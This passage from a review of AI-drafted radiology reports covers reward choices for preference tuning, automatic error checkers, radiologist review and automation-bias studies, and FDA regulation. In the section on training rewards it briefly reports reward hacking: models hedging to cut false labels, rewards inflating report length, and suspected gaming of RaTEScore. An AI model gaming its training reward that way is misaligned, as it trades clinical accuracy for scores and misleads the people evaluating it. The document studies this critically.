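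The full method reduced both kinds of error. By the same approximation as above, correct labels rose from about 43 to 46 for every 100 labels in the reference reports, and false ones fell from about 39 to 34. However, the scoring ignored findings that a report described as uncertain, so a model could also lower its count of false labels by hedging. Adding the classifier's findings to the prompt reduced omissions more than reinforcement learning did. Recall had already risen from 0.353 to 0.431 during SFT with the classifier, three times the later increase from reinforcement learning.

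### Which errors each reward encourages

| Reward | What happened in training | Likely effect on errors |
|---|---|---|
| CheXbert F1 | Recall rose from 0.386 to as much as 0.614, and false labels from 49 to 63 per 100 | Fewer omissions, more fabrications |
| GREEN | Reports grew to as much as 2.5 times their original length | Repetition, and probably more fabrications |
| RadGraph F1 | Reports shrank from 207 characters to 93 in RadVLM | More omissions |
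| RadCliQ | Reports shrank by 17% while CheXbert F1 rose | Unclear, because the researchers gave only combined scores |
| BLEU-4 | Precision and recall both rose slightly | Slightly fewer of both |

Hein and colleagues did not count fabrications separately, so the entry for GREEN is based partly on its formula, which can favour mentioning a finding that is probably absent. CRIMSON sets a higher threshold for mentioning a finding and would probably have the opposite effect if used as a reward, but none of these teams trained with it.

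The results depend on the starting model and the settings as well as the reward. Rewarding RadGraph F1 ruined RadVLM's reports but slightly improved those of Guo and colleagues' model. *Astra* (2026) compares four rewards on CT and reports that rule-based ones were more stable than those that depend on another model. When the reward was RaTEScore, a metric that compares medical terms, scores for wording fell sharply, and the researchers suspected reward hacking.

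Combining rewards makes any single weakness harder to exploit. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, a Microsoft team combined a mixture of four scores based on RadCliQ with a language model's count of clinical errors as the reward. Errors per report declined steadily with this reward, but fluctuated without falling consistently when the error count was left out. The team measured the decline with the same language-model metric it had rewarded, so the result does not rule out reward hacking, but it suggests that a reward like RadCliQ cannot be relied on to reduce clinical errors.

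### What radiologists have confirmed

To confirm that training toward a score reduces errors, radiologists would need to compare drafts from the same model before and after tuning, without knowing which were which. None of the studies of score-based training described here reports such a comparison on a useful scale. Gundersen and colleagues used only automatic scores, as did Lu and colleagues. Guo and colleagues reported automatic scores and two example cases. In one case, reinforcement learning removed three fabricated findings.

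The Microsoft team had four radiologists assess drafts from its final model, GPT-5, MedGemma and MedVersa. The radiologists counted the fewest clinically significant false findings and omissions in the final model's drafts. This is good evidence that the final model was better than the other three. But the comparison doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the models also differ in their training data and design, and the team did not include its model from before reinforcement learning.

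*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a blinded comparison in which six physicians judged the tuned system's drafts against the original reports for ten MIMIC-CXR images. Their votes were nearly even, with a slight preference for the drafts. Ten images are too few to detect a modest difference or a rare dangerous error. The physicians also didn't see drafts from the untuned system, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the training helped.

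*Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* comes closest to the right comparison, though its method uses no score. The dispreferred version is a random report on another patient. A radiologist preferred the tuned model's drafts to the original's by 33 to 7, which is very unlikely to be chance. But there was only one reader, the description does not mention blinding, and the preferences don't measure how many errors the drafts contain. One draft that the researchers present as an improvement describes a large right pleural effusion and then a "small to moderate" one on the same side.

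### Whether the scores are good enough to train on

The best argument for score-based training is that a score can reward a model for reporting an abnormality, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives it little reason to learn rare findings. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) reports a related experiment with a model that filled in a checklist of findings. After supervised training on 1,331 images, the model marked nothing as present on 432 of 476 records, although more than four-fifths of the images had at least one finding.

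Automatic scores also make it practical to train on errors that the model currently makes, which edited pairs may not cover. Several of the gains extended to metrics and hospitals not used in training. For example, Lu and colleagues' model had the best CheXbert F1 of the compared methods on IU X-Ray, a dataset it was not trained on, although the score was only 0.230. In *Astra*, the gains on CT were larger on datasets that differed from the training data.

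The main objection is that these checks are less independent than they appear. CheXbert F1, RadGraph F1, GREEN and BERTScore all compare a draft with the same reference report, so an omission in that report can distort all four at once. Jeong and colleagues found that variations in reporting practice affect established metrics enough to change how models rank. A model trained to improve such a metric may therefore partly be learning to write like one hospital's radiologists.

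A single score for the whole report also gives imprecise feedback. *Beyond Language Optimization* (2026) argues that it cannot identify which of several findings was wrong, and that even more detailed rewards do not directly improve how the model represents abnormalities in the image. *HERO* (2026) addresses the first problem by giving separate feedback on segments and individual tokens, and reports fewer fabrications on MIMIC-CXR as a result.

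These objections apply more to reinforcement learning than to choosing between a few reports that a model has already written, as in CheXalign. Choosing between existing reports limits how far training can exploit a flaw in the score, though the 140-word reports show that this limit is loose. Thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning give the model far more opportunity to find a flaw. A metric that ranks finished drafts well can still be a poor reward, and BLEU-4 shows that a metric can also be a good reward despite ranking drafts poorly.

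## Catching errors in a finished draft: automatic checks and radiologist review

Training reduces errors but does not eliminate them, so hospitals need ways to catch the rest. Software can check a draft before a radiologist opens it, and the radiologist can then compare it with the image. The automatic checks find some unsupported statements, but most cannot detect an abnormality the draft omits. Radiologists usually work faster with drafts, but researchers have rarely counted how many of a draft's errors end up in the signed report.

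### Comparing several drafts of the same image

If a model is guessing, it may guess differently each time. Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024), in *RadFlag*, used this to check drafts without access to the model's inner workings:

1. The model writes the draft with little randomness, then writes ten more reports on the same X-ray with more randomness.
2. GPT-4 counts how many of the ten support each sentence in the draft.
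3. Software flags sentences with too little support. For MedVersa, one of the two models tested, the threshold was six supporting reports out of ten.

The team tested RadFlag on 208 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The radiologists' reports did not fully support 522 of the 1,428 sentences in MedVersa's drafts. RadFlag flagged 147 of these (28%), along with 54 supported sentences, so 73% of its flags were right. In drafts from the other model, RaDialog, it flagged 24% of the unsupported sentences, and 71% of its flags were right. GPT-4 also labeled the sentences as supported or unsupported, and its labels matched clinicians' judgments on 84% of the sentences they checked.

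Sentences that RadFlag doesn't flag are only slightly more reliable than average. In MedVersa's drafts, 31% of them were unsupported, compared with 37% of all sentences. RadFlag flagged 7 of the 11 unsupported sentences about bones and muscles and 54 of the 141 about tubes and other devices, but only 9 of the 72 about the pleura, the lining around the lungs, where effusions and pneumothoraces occur.

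The method was more useful for sorting whole reports. The 57 MedVersa drafts with at least two flagged sentences averaged 4.2 unsupported sentences, compared with 1.9 for the other 151. A hospital could withhold the worst drafts and have radiologists dictate those reports from scratch.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RadFlag assumes a model is less confident when it is wrong. If a model fabricates the same finding every time, the ten extra reports will contain it too. Merlin's repeated reports of a hysterectomy on CT might therefore pass this check easily. Preference tuning could also weaken the method, because it tends to make a model's outputs more alike whether or not they are correct. The researchers did not test the effect of preference tuning.

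### Reading the model's internal states

Hardy, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *ReXTrust*, instead used the internal states of the drafting model, MedVersa. As MedVersa writes each token, one of its middle layers produces 4,096 numbers, called a hidden state, which reflect both the image and the text so far. ReXTrust, a small neural network, takes the hidden states for one claim and estimates the risk that the claim is unsupported. The team trained it on drafts for 1,923 studies and tested it on 424 studies of other patients. GPT-4o labeled each claim by comparing it with the radiologist's report.

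ReXTrust gave an unsupported claim a higher risk score than a supported one 87.5% of the time, compared with 80% for RadFlag and 50% for guessing. For clinically significant claims, ReXTrust's figure was 89.6%. These figures measure how well the tools rank claims. The share of errors they would catch depends on the threshold a hospital chooses.

Its accuracy also varied by finding. Among the clinically relevant claims with the highest and lowest risk scores, its F1 score was 0.91 for pneumonia and 0.84 for pleural effusion, but only 0.62 for pneumothorax and 0.58 for tubes. It would therefore be least reliable on pneumothorax and tubes, the findings that matter most for a patient with a new central line.

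ReXTrust needs access to the drafting model's internal states, which a hospital that buys a commercial product may not have. Developers would probably have to retrain ReXTrust after each round of preference tuning, since tuning changes those states.

### Checking claims against the image

Both methods rely on the model that wrote the draft, so if that model misread the image, the check may repeat the mistake. A separate model that examines the X-ray can avoid this. *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes one that estimates whether each finding in a draft is real and where on the image it should be.

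To train the checker, the researchers made false versions of real findings from radiologists' reports. They reversed a finding ("no edema" instead of "edema"), moved it to another part of the image, or replaced it with one the patient didn't have. On four datasets, the checker distinguished real findings from false ones with 90–94% accuracy.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because false findings far outnumbered real ones. The MS-CXR dataset had 24,338 false findings and 2,247 real ones. If its test portion had the same mix, calling every finding false would score 92%, and the checker scored 94%. On the other three datasets, calling every finding false would score 73–87%, compared with 90–92% for the checker.

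They also ran the checker on drafts from seven models, including MAIRA-2. Its average error score for each model was very close to the score calculated from the reference annotations, with a concordance of 0.997, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because averages can match even when a checker misjudges many individual statements, this result supports using the checker to compare models more than to catch a particular fabrication.

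A later step is to correct the draft automatically. In *Automatic Correction of Generative AI Reports using Fact-Checking Model-guided LLMs*, Mahmood, Yan and Syeda-Mahmood used a language model to delete findings that the checker rejected. The model could also change "no pneumothorax" to "pneumothorax" when the checker marked the denial as wrong. They report that automatic quality scores rose by 17–30%. Mahmood, Reyes and colleagues (2024) reported a gain of over 40% for an earlier version in *Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports*. But if the checker is wrong, the correction adds a new error, and a radiologist who sees only the corrected text won't know that the checker contradicted the draft. Flagging the sentence instead would let the radiologist see the disagreement.

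This checker examines only findings that the draft mentions, and Mahmood and colleagues left omissions to future work. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) presents RAD-LINTER, a tool that checks for some omissions. An image classifier gives each of nine findings a score, and a small language model compares the scores with the report. If a finding scores above 0.6, the tool flags a report that denies it, hedges about it or leaves it out. If it scores below 0.2, the tool flags a report that asserts it.

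The researchers took pairs of real reports and combined each report with two sets of scores from other patients, one consistent with the report and one not. A tool that used only the report or only the scores would be right half the time. RAD-LINTER was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 80.5% for a set of keyword rules. The two did about equally well on omissions. The language model's advantage came from interpreting how reports described the findings.

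The 98.5% figure measures agreement with the classifier's scores, not with the patient's condition. If the classifier and the drafting model both miss a small pneumothorax, RAD-LINTER will not flag it. Radiologists wrote the reports, so RAD-LINTER's performance on model drafts is still unknown.

### Proofreading the text

Other tools check only the report's text. In *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*, the Radiological Society of North America reports that Yifan Peng of Weill Cornell Medicine and colleagues trained language models to find four kinds of error in chest X-ray reports. The best model had an F1 score of 0.78 on test reports, many of which GPT-4 had written.

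The team then ran two models on 55,339 real reports from a New York hospital. Both models flagged the same type of error in 606 of them, and two radiologists reviewed 200 of those. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025) gives the results by type.

| Type of error | Both radiologists confirmed it | At least one confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as a missing "no" | 12 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
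| Change since an earlier scan | 15 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Left and right confused | 30 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Transcription | 42 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Total | 99 of 200 | 163 of 200 |

The table shows how often a flag was right, but not how many errors the models missed. False alarms are common with such tools. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (2025) traces many of them to superficial comparisons, for example between a date in the header and the body of the report. Rereading each suspected contradiction in the context of the whole report removed some of these false alarms. The tool found few real errors in public collections of radiologists' reports: 14 in MIMIC-III, which includes CT, MRI and ultrasound reports, and two each in CheXpert and Open-i.

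Proofreading can catch an error when one part of a report contradicts another, such as a left effusion in the findings and a right one in the impression. It can't detect a fluent fabrication that fits the rest of the text. Tests with planted errors may hide this weakness. In an earlier version of their test, Cheng and colleagues inserted errors into the report text, and a model that received only the text still scored well. The edits probably left clues that a drafting model's own errors would not leave.

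Invented comparisons are an exception, because a hospital's software records whether the model received an earlier scan. If the model didn't receive one, a keyword search can flag "unchanged" without analyzing the image.

The table applies each check to the draft for the patient with the new central line.

| Check | Fabricated opacity | "Unchanged" | Pneumothorax that the draft never mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
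| Comparing several drafts (RadFlag) | Flagged if too few of the other drafts support it | Probably missed, because a draft that mentions the effusion without a comparison still counts as support | Missed |
| Internal states (ReXTrust) | Flagged if its risk score is high enough | Possibly flagged | Missed |
| Image-based fact-checker | Flagged if the checker reads the image correctly | Missed, because the checker ignores comparisons | Missed |
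| Image classifier and language model (RAD-LINTER) | Flagged if the classifier covers opacities and gives a low score | Missed | Flagged if the classifier covers pneumothorax and gives a high score |
| Text proofreading | Missed | Flagged only if the software knows there was no earlier scan | Missed |

If the draft had included the words "no pneumothorax", the first four checks could have tested that claim. Drafts are therefore easier to check when they explicitly rule out an abnormality than when they don't mention it.

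### Drafts in live use at Northwestern

The most detailed evidence on radiologist review in routine care comes from Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in Illinois. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, June 2025) covers AI-drafted reports for X-rays of all parts of the body. The model drafted each report from the current images, an earlier imaging study if one existed, and basic clinical information. Radiologists had to attest that they had interpreted the images independently.

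The researchers compared 11,980 reports that radiologists wrote using AI drafts between November 2023 and April 2024 to 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they began using the tool. Twelve radiologists read the chest X-rays, and 15 read the other images. The average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5%, but the estimate is quite uncertain, and the saving could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the drafts did not become faster over the same period.

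Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the studies, half of which predated the tool, without knowing which reports had started as drafts. They found no significant difference between the two groups in accuracy, omissions or extraneous content. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of the earlier ones.

These results are reassuring about average quality, but they can't show how well radiologists caught the drafts' errors, because Huang and colleagues did not count the errors in the drafts and check how many remained in the signed reports. Radiologists made a median of 31 word changes per 100 words for chest X-rays and 63 per 100 for other X-rays, but some of these changes were stylistic.

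The quality checks were also too coarse to detect a small rise in dangerous errors. If such an error survived in 1% of reports, reviewers would expect to see only about four in 400. Later corrections are an even weaker signal, because someone has to notice the error first. Since the study was not randomised, other changes over time could have affected the results.

A separate part of the study gives some idea of how often the drafts missed an urgent finding. For 11 weeks, software searched the drafts for 97,651 imaging studies to find unexpected pneumothoraces, without alerting anyone. Radiologists had reported 33 pneumothoraces that met the criteria and had notified the clinical team about them. The software flagged 24 of these (73%). In the other nine cases, the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax, although radiologists had called eight of them small, suspected or uncertain.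 These figures exclude any pneumothorax that both the draft and the radiologist missed.

One draft also identified, soon after the X-ray, a large pneumothorax that a preliminary human reading missed. The emergency department discharged the patient after that reading and called them back six hours later.

Northwestern has since introduced AI-drafted reports for CT scans. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey) describes a study of 52,230 scans in which reporting became nearly a quarter more efficient. The time saving alone does not show whether radiologists checked the scans as thoroughly.

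### Experiments with drafts

In a reader study, researchers can control which drafts radiologists see. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* describes a 2025 study in which five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays. Drafts from AIRead, the model that did best in the Seoul comparison, saved an average of 14 seconds per image and helped the radiologists detect more of certain findings.

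In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) planted errors in simulated AI drafts of chest CT reports. One board-certified radiologist and two residents read 20 scans, editing a standard all-normal template for half of their readings and a simulated AI draft for the other half. GPT-4 made the drafts from the original reports and introduced one to three errors into half of them, including both false and missed findings.

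The median reporting time fell 24%, from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft, though one reader's average time rose. Another radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per signed report with drafts and 0.38 with templates. The difference was not statistically significant, and the totals were only about 8 errors with drafts and 11 with templates.

If half of the 30 readings with drafts contained planted errors, the readers faced 15 to 45 of them. Eight errors remained, which suggests that the readers corrected many of the planted ones. But some planted errors may have been too minor to count, and the paper doesn't separate planted errors that survived from abnormalities the readers missed themselves, or false findings from omissions. Four of the researchers, including the senior one, worked for the company a2z Radiology AI.

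Radiologists can miss planted errors even when finding them is their only task. Corbière and colleagues had four radiologists mark errors in CT reports that a language model had altered. In reports with five to seven planted errors, they marked an average of 4.2. They judged 71% of the fabricated findings clinically insignificant, although the researchers had meant every planted error to be significant. Extra findings are often benign, so a busy radiologist might leave some false ones in a report because they seem harmless.

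### When radiologists follow a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking the evidence, or even when the evidence contradicts it. Most experiments on it involve mammograms and short suggestions rather than draft reports. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* says there is also controlled evidence for chest X-rays and pathology, but not for ultrasound.

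*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment that found the largest effects, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

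Looking at the image before seeing the AI's suggestion may not help much. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Radiologists followed the altered rating in 36% of cases when they saw it first, and changed a correct answer to match it in 34% when they saw it after making their own assessment. The article reports that heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates.

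A draft report could be more persuasive than a rating because it is fluent and detailed. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no direct test of it. A study from Seoul, described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, comes close to such a test. It found that high-quality explanations from a language model encouraged readers of chest images to accept its correct advice, but could also lead them to rely too much on its wrong advice. The researchers thought expertise might offer some protection.

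### Are omissions harder to notice than fabrications?

A fabricated finding at least gives the radiologist a place on the image to check, which an omission does not. Software that highlights findings in the text can make this worse. Acosta and colleagues highlighted every abnormal statement in their drafts, true or false, but an omitted finding had no text to highlight.

The best evidence that this matters is a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The software had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked a cancer that wasn't there in another 14.

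| Type of case | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI missed the cancer | Share of cancers that readers found (median) | 71% | 39% |
| AI marked a false cancer | Share of healthy patients that readers correctly cleared (median) | 21% | 39% |

When the software did not mark a cancer, the readers missed almost half of those they would otherwise have found. They handled false marks better than expected and cleared more healthy patients than they had without AI. In the cases with missed cancers, their eyes paused on the image slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that the readers searched less when the software did not highlight the right area. The change in eye movements was small, so some readers may also have seen the cancer and dismissed it because the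 software had not marked it.

However, both results could partly reflect a general shift towards reporting less. Readers who became less willing to report findings in the second session would find fewer cancers and also clear more healthy patients. The session with AI always came second, so the study can't fully separate this shift from the effect of the AI. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only one company's software and that the readers had little experience with it.

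Other studies show that readers do follow false alarms. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong ratings misled even the most experienced radiologists. The data support the idea that omissions are harder to catch on mammograms, but no comparable study has tested this for draft reports. At Northwestern, reviewers found no difference in omissions between reports written with and without drafts, though a review of 800 imaging studies could easily miss a modest difference.

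If the same pattern holds for drafts, it affects how developers should tune the models that write them. Several of the preference-tuning methods reduced omissions but added fabrications, which would be a good trade if radiologists reliably deleted false findings but seldom noticed missing ones. For mammography software, Taib and colleagues similarly recommend giving priority to reducing missed cancers. They also caution about the number of marks, because the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 with four or more. A draft full of false findings could take up the time it was supposed to save the radiologist.

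### What the companies report

Two companies have published early results for drafting products that do not yet have FDA clearance. Cognita reported preliminary figures in which its chest X-ray product made interpretation 18% more efficient and improved the detection of various findings by 16–65% (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*).

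Harrison.ai's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026), reports that drafts cut reporting time by 49% (95% confidence interval 43–54%) in a pilot reader study. In a separate internal validation across 14 important findings, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.

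The 63% shows only that the drafts could help. A radiologist still has to notice the extra finding in the draft, check it against the image and accept it. The figure also covers only abnormalities that the radiologist missed, so it excludes those that the radiologist would have found alone but might overlook because the draft omits them.

For example, suppose that 100 patients each have one abnormality, and an unaided radiologist finds 90 of them. If the drafts contain 63% of the other ten, the radiologist could find about six more. Now suppose that the drafts omit 20 of the 90, and the radiologist overlooks a third of those, or about seven, because the draft does not mention them. The radiologist would then find slightly fewer abnormalities with drafts than without. These numbers are hypothetical apart from the 63%, but the loss in the mammography study was larger than a third.

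The companies' headline figures also don't measure how many fabrications the drafts contained, how many the radiologists deleted, or how many remained in the signed reports. These counts matter more when the time saving is large, because a radiologist who finishes in half the time may be typing less or checking less.

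## How regulators have handled software that reads images and drafts reports

Companies cannot sell a tool that drafts radiology reports in the United States until the FDA authorizes it. As of early December 2026, the agency is not known to have authorized any product that writes free text from an image. Its rules for radiology software developed around products with one narrow task, such as marking possible lung nodules. The FDA has started asking how it should test generative AI, but it has not set requirements yet.

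### Four classes of image-reading software

Most radiology AI reaches the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally marketed, called the predicate. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, counts at least 255 radiology AI devices that the FDA cleared this way in 2025.

The FDA groups the software by what it does with an image. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) lists four classes of computer-aided detection or diagnosis (CAD) software.

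| Class | What the software does | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (CADe) | Marks places that may be abnormal | Readers find more with the software than without it |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | Assesses a lesion suspicious for cancer that the user has already found | Readers diagnose better with the software than without it |
| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Does both | Readers improve at both |
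| Triage (CADt) | Moves urgent cases up the radiologist's list | The software is accurate on its own and fast enough |

Innolitics, a consultancy that guides companies through FDA review, keeps a database of clearances that includes examples of this evidence. The main test for RevealAI-Lung, a diagnosis product, was whether radiologists could distinguish malignant from benign lung nodules better with the software's score. Testing for MammoSightAI, a triage product, did not require radiologists to use the software. According to the Innolitics entry, the software was tested on 1,019 mammogram cases and had to rank a cancer case above a cancer-free one more than 95% of the time, which it did 96.3% of the time.

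A product's regulatory class depends on its output, not on the type of model inside it. The FDA cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray product in September 2026. It is built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, but Imaging Technology News describes the product as detection software.

### Why free text fits these classes badly

The four-sentence draft for the patient with the new central line spans several classes because it detects an effusion, diagnoses a possible pneumonia, checks the position of a tube and describes a change over time. The diagnosis class covers lesions suspicious for cancer, not pneumonia. The FDA also holds that detection and diagnosis need different tests, so evidence for one would not cover the other.

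The number of possible findings is a bigger problem. Companies usually validate a product by showing that it catches one finding reliably. Sham Sokka of DeepHealth told Palmer that a drafting tool, which could report thousands of findings, must also be highly specific, meaning it rarely reports something that isn't there. Suppose a model checks for 100 findings and wrongly reports each one in 1% of patients who don't have it. If these errors are independent, 63% of healthy patients will have at least one false finding in their draft.

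Models are hard to test on rare findings. If a finding appears in one of every 500 scans, a company needs about 50,000 consecutive scans to collect 100 examples. It can search archives for more, but not for every finding a model might report. "That would be infeasible," Louis Blankemeier of Cognita told Palmer. Each finding also comes with a location, a severity and sometimes a comparison, any of which can be wrong.

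Free text also changes what the radiologist contributes. *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* (AuntMinnie) quotes the FDA's definition of detection software, which says the software is not supposed to replace a qualified radiologist's review. A drafting tool has the same official role, but it supplies a complete report, including statements that organs are normal. If the radiologist signs the report without looking closely, the draft has in effect replaced the review.

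Without a cleared drafting tool to serve as a predicate, the first such tool may need the FDA's De Novo pathway for new types of device with low or moderate risk. A company could instead seek clearance for a few findings at a time, but it would lose much of the advantage of a model that can describe the whole image.

### A cleared product that writes reports from fixed terms

One product comes close to being a cleared drafting tool. On July 28, 2026, the FDA cleared breast ultrasound software (K260303) from See-Mode, a company owned by DeepHealth. According to the FDA's clearance document, the software locates a single suspicious lesion in two perpendicular views. It describes the lesion's shape, orientation, margin, echo pattern and posterior features (how the tissue behind it looks) in terms from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging. It also assigns a BI-RADS category, which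 indicates how suspicious the lesion is. The software then puts these results into a report that a physician can edit and must approve.

DeepHealth's marketing of its breast ultrasound software is broader than the product's FDA clearance. Imaging Technology News' *AI-Powered Breast Ultrasound Receives FDA Clearance* (2026) includes the company's description of a "comprehensive radiology report" with findings and impressions. The FDA cleared the product as detection and diagnosis software for soft-tissue lesions, with an earlier breast ultrasound product as its predicate.

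When a report uses a fixed vocabulary, researchers can test each descriptor separately, which they couldn't do for every statement a free-text model might write. In a study of See-Mode's earlier thyroid product, 18 radiologists read 600 cases with and without the software, and the researchers scored each descriptor. The Innolitics entry shows that agreement on a nodule's margin rose from 57.3% to 73.5%, and agreement on its overall risk level from 51.1% to 60.0%.

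The breast software can also make fewer kinds of errors. It can mark the wrong area or call an irregular margin smooth, but nothing in the FDA's description suggests that it could write "unchanged" or describe a disease in another organ. Its clearance shows that the FDA will accept a report assembled from an image analysis when the software can make only a small set of statements, but it is weak evidence of how the agency would treat a model that can write anything.

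### Summarising findings and analysing images

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. AuntMinnie lists four criteria, all of which the software has to meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other diagnostic signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
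4. It lets that professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

A model that writes a report from an X-ray fails the first criterion, however carefully a radiologist checks the result.

The FDA explained how it applies these criteria in guidance it published on January 6, 2026, and replaced with a new version on January 29. One example in the guidance is software that proposes a summary of a radiologist's findings for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told AuntMinnie that the 2022 guidance would have treated this software as a regulated device because of the recommendation.

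The exemption does not cover software that also reads the image. In a parallel example from the guidance, reported by National Law Review, software that proposes a treatment plan for a patient diagnosed with cognitive impairment can be exempt, but not if the same function also analyses the patient's PET scan.

Suppose the radiologist dictates "small pneumothorax at the top of the right lung" for the patient with the new line. Software that turns this dictation into an impression and recommends a follow-up X-ray could qualify for the lighter regulatory treatment. If the software instead detects the pneumothorax from the image, it is a device, even if it produces the same sentence.

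Some of this flexibility depends on how the FDA chooses to enforce the law. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency has not changed its reading of the law on software that gives a single recommendation, but will not enforce the requirements when only one recommendation is "clinically appropriate", a term it does not define. Future FDA leaders could reverse this policy without a change in the law.

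Products that divide the work between several models are harder to classify. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes a tool that collects findings from image-reading models chosen by the radiology practice and writes them into the radiologist's template. The writing step may not process the image, but the findings don't come from a radiologist, so the guidance's example does not clearly cover it. The division makes little difference to the patient, because if the first model fabricates an opacity, the second will write it into the report.

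### Harrison.ai's petition for fewer reviews

Harrison.ai, which makes detection software and a report-drafting model, asked the FDA in October 2025 to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. The petition covered the four CAD classes but not software that drafts reports. The FDA's answer is still relevant here because it addressed how far radiologists can serve as a safeguard.

Under the proposal, a company with at least one CAD clearance could have released further CAD products without a new review. It could have done the same with triage products only if it already had a triage clearance. Companies would still have had to meet the existing requirements for each class, monitor their products after release, and sell only to sites that trained their users.

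In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai argues that slow regulation is harming patients. It cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports the petition's claim that companies often sell reduced versions of their products in the US. Harrison.ai promotes systems that check for more than 100 findings at once, but its nine FDA clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CT.

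Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the exemption. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) warned that radiology AI can miss findings or delay diagnoses without anyone noticing, whereas a broken machine is usually obvious. It also argued that success with one product does not carry over to another, since a model for mammograms is used on different images and patients than one for lung nodules.

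The American College of Radiology did not reject the idea outright but proposed tighter conditions in case the FDA accepted it. Its members worried that hospitals would have to take over checking products, which they are not specifically paid to do. Large hospitals might manage this, but small practices would have to trust the manufacturer.

The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. It argued mainly that one clearance does not show that a company can develop and test its next product properly. As evidence, it cited several years of cleared devices in one CAD category. It had put every one of those applications on hold, partly because of problems with performance testing or results, even though many of the companies already had an authorized CAD product.

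Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same record, arguing that if every applicant runs into trouble, the FDA's expectations may be the problem. The record shows that companies and reviewers often disagree about what good testing is. It cannot settle the dispute alone because it does not show how many of the products would have harmed patients without the extra review.

The FDA suggested that companies use a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) instead. In a PCCP, a company describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA approves the plan in advance. Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but said that PCCPs do not reduce the evidence needed for products that cover many findings. RSNA wants PCCPs to be mandatory and to let radiologists report problems directly to the FDA.

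Another round of preference tuning for a drafting model would fit naturally in such a plan. The approved tests would have to count fabrications and omissions separately, since tuning can reduce one while increasing the other.

### Whether radiologists would notice a worse model

The petition also claimed that "licensed radiologists" readily detect changes in CAD software that could affect safety, either by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA rejected this claim, pointing out that no one may know whether the software and the radiologist were right about an individual patient until a misdiagnosis has already done harm. In breast screening, a physician often needs a biopsy to tell a true alarm from a false one.

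This may be the part of the decision that matters most for draft reports, although the FDA was not discussing them. Every company with a drafting tool relies on radiologists to catch the tool's errors. If radiologists cannot reliably notice when a detection product gets worse, they are unlikely to do better with a model that makes many kinds of statements.

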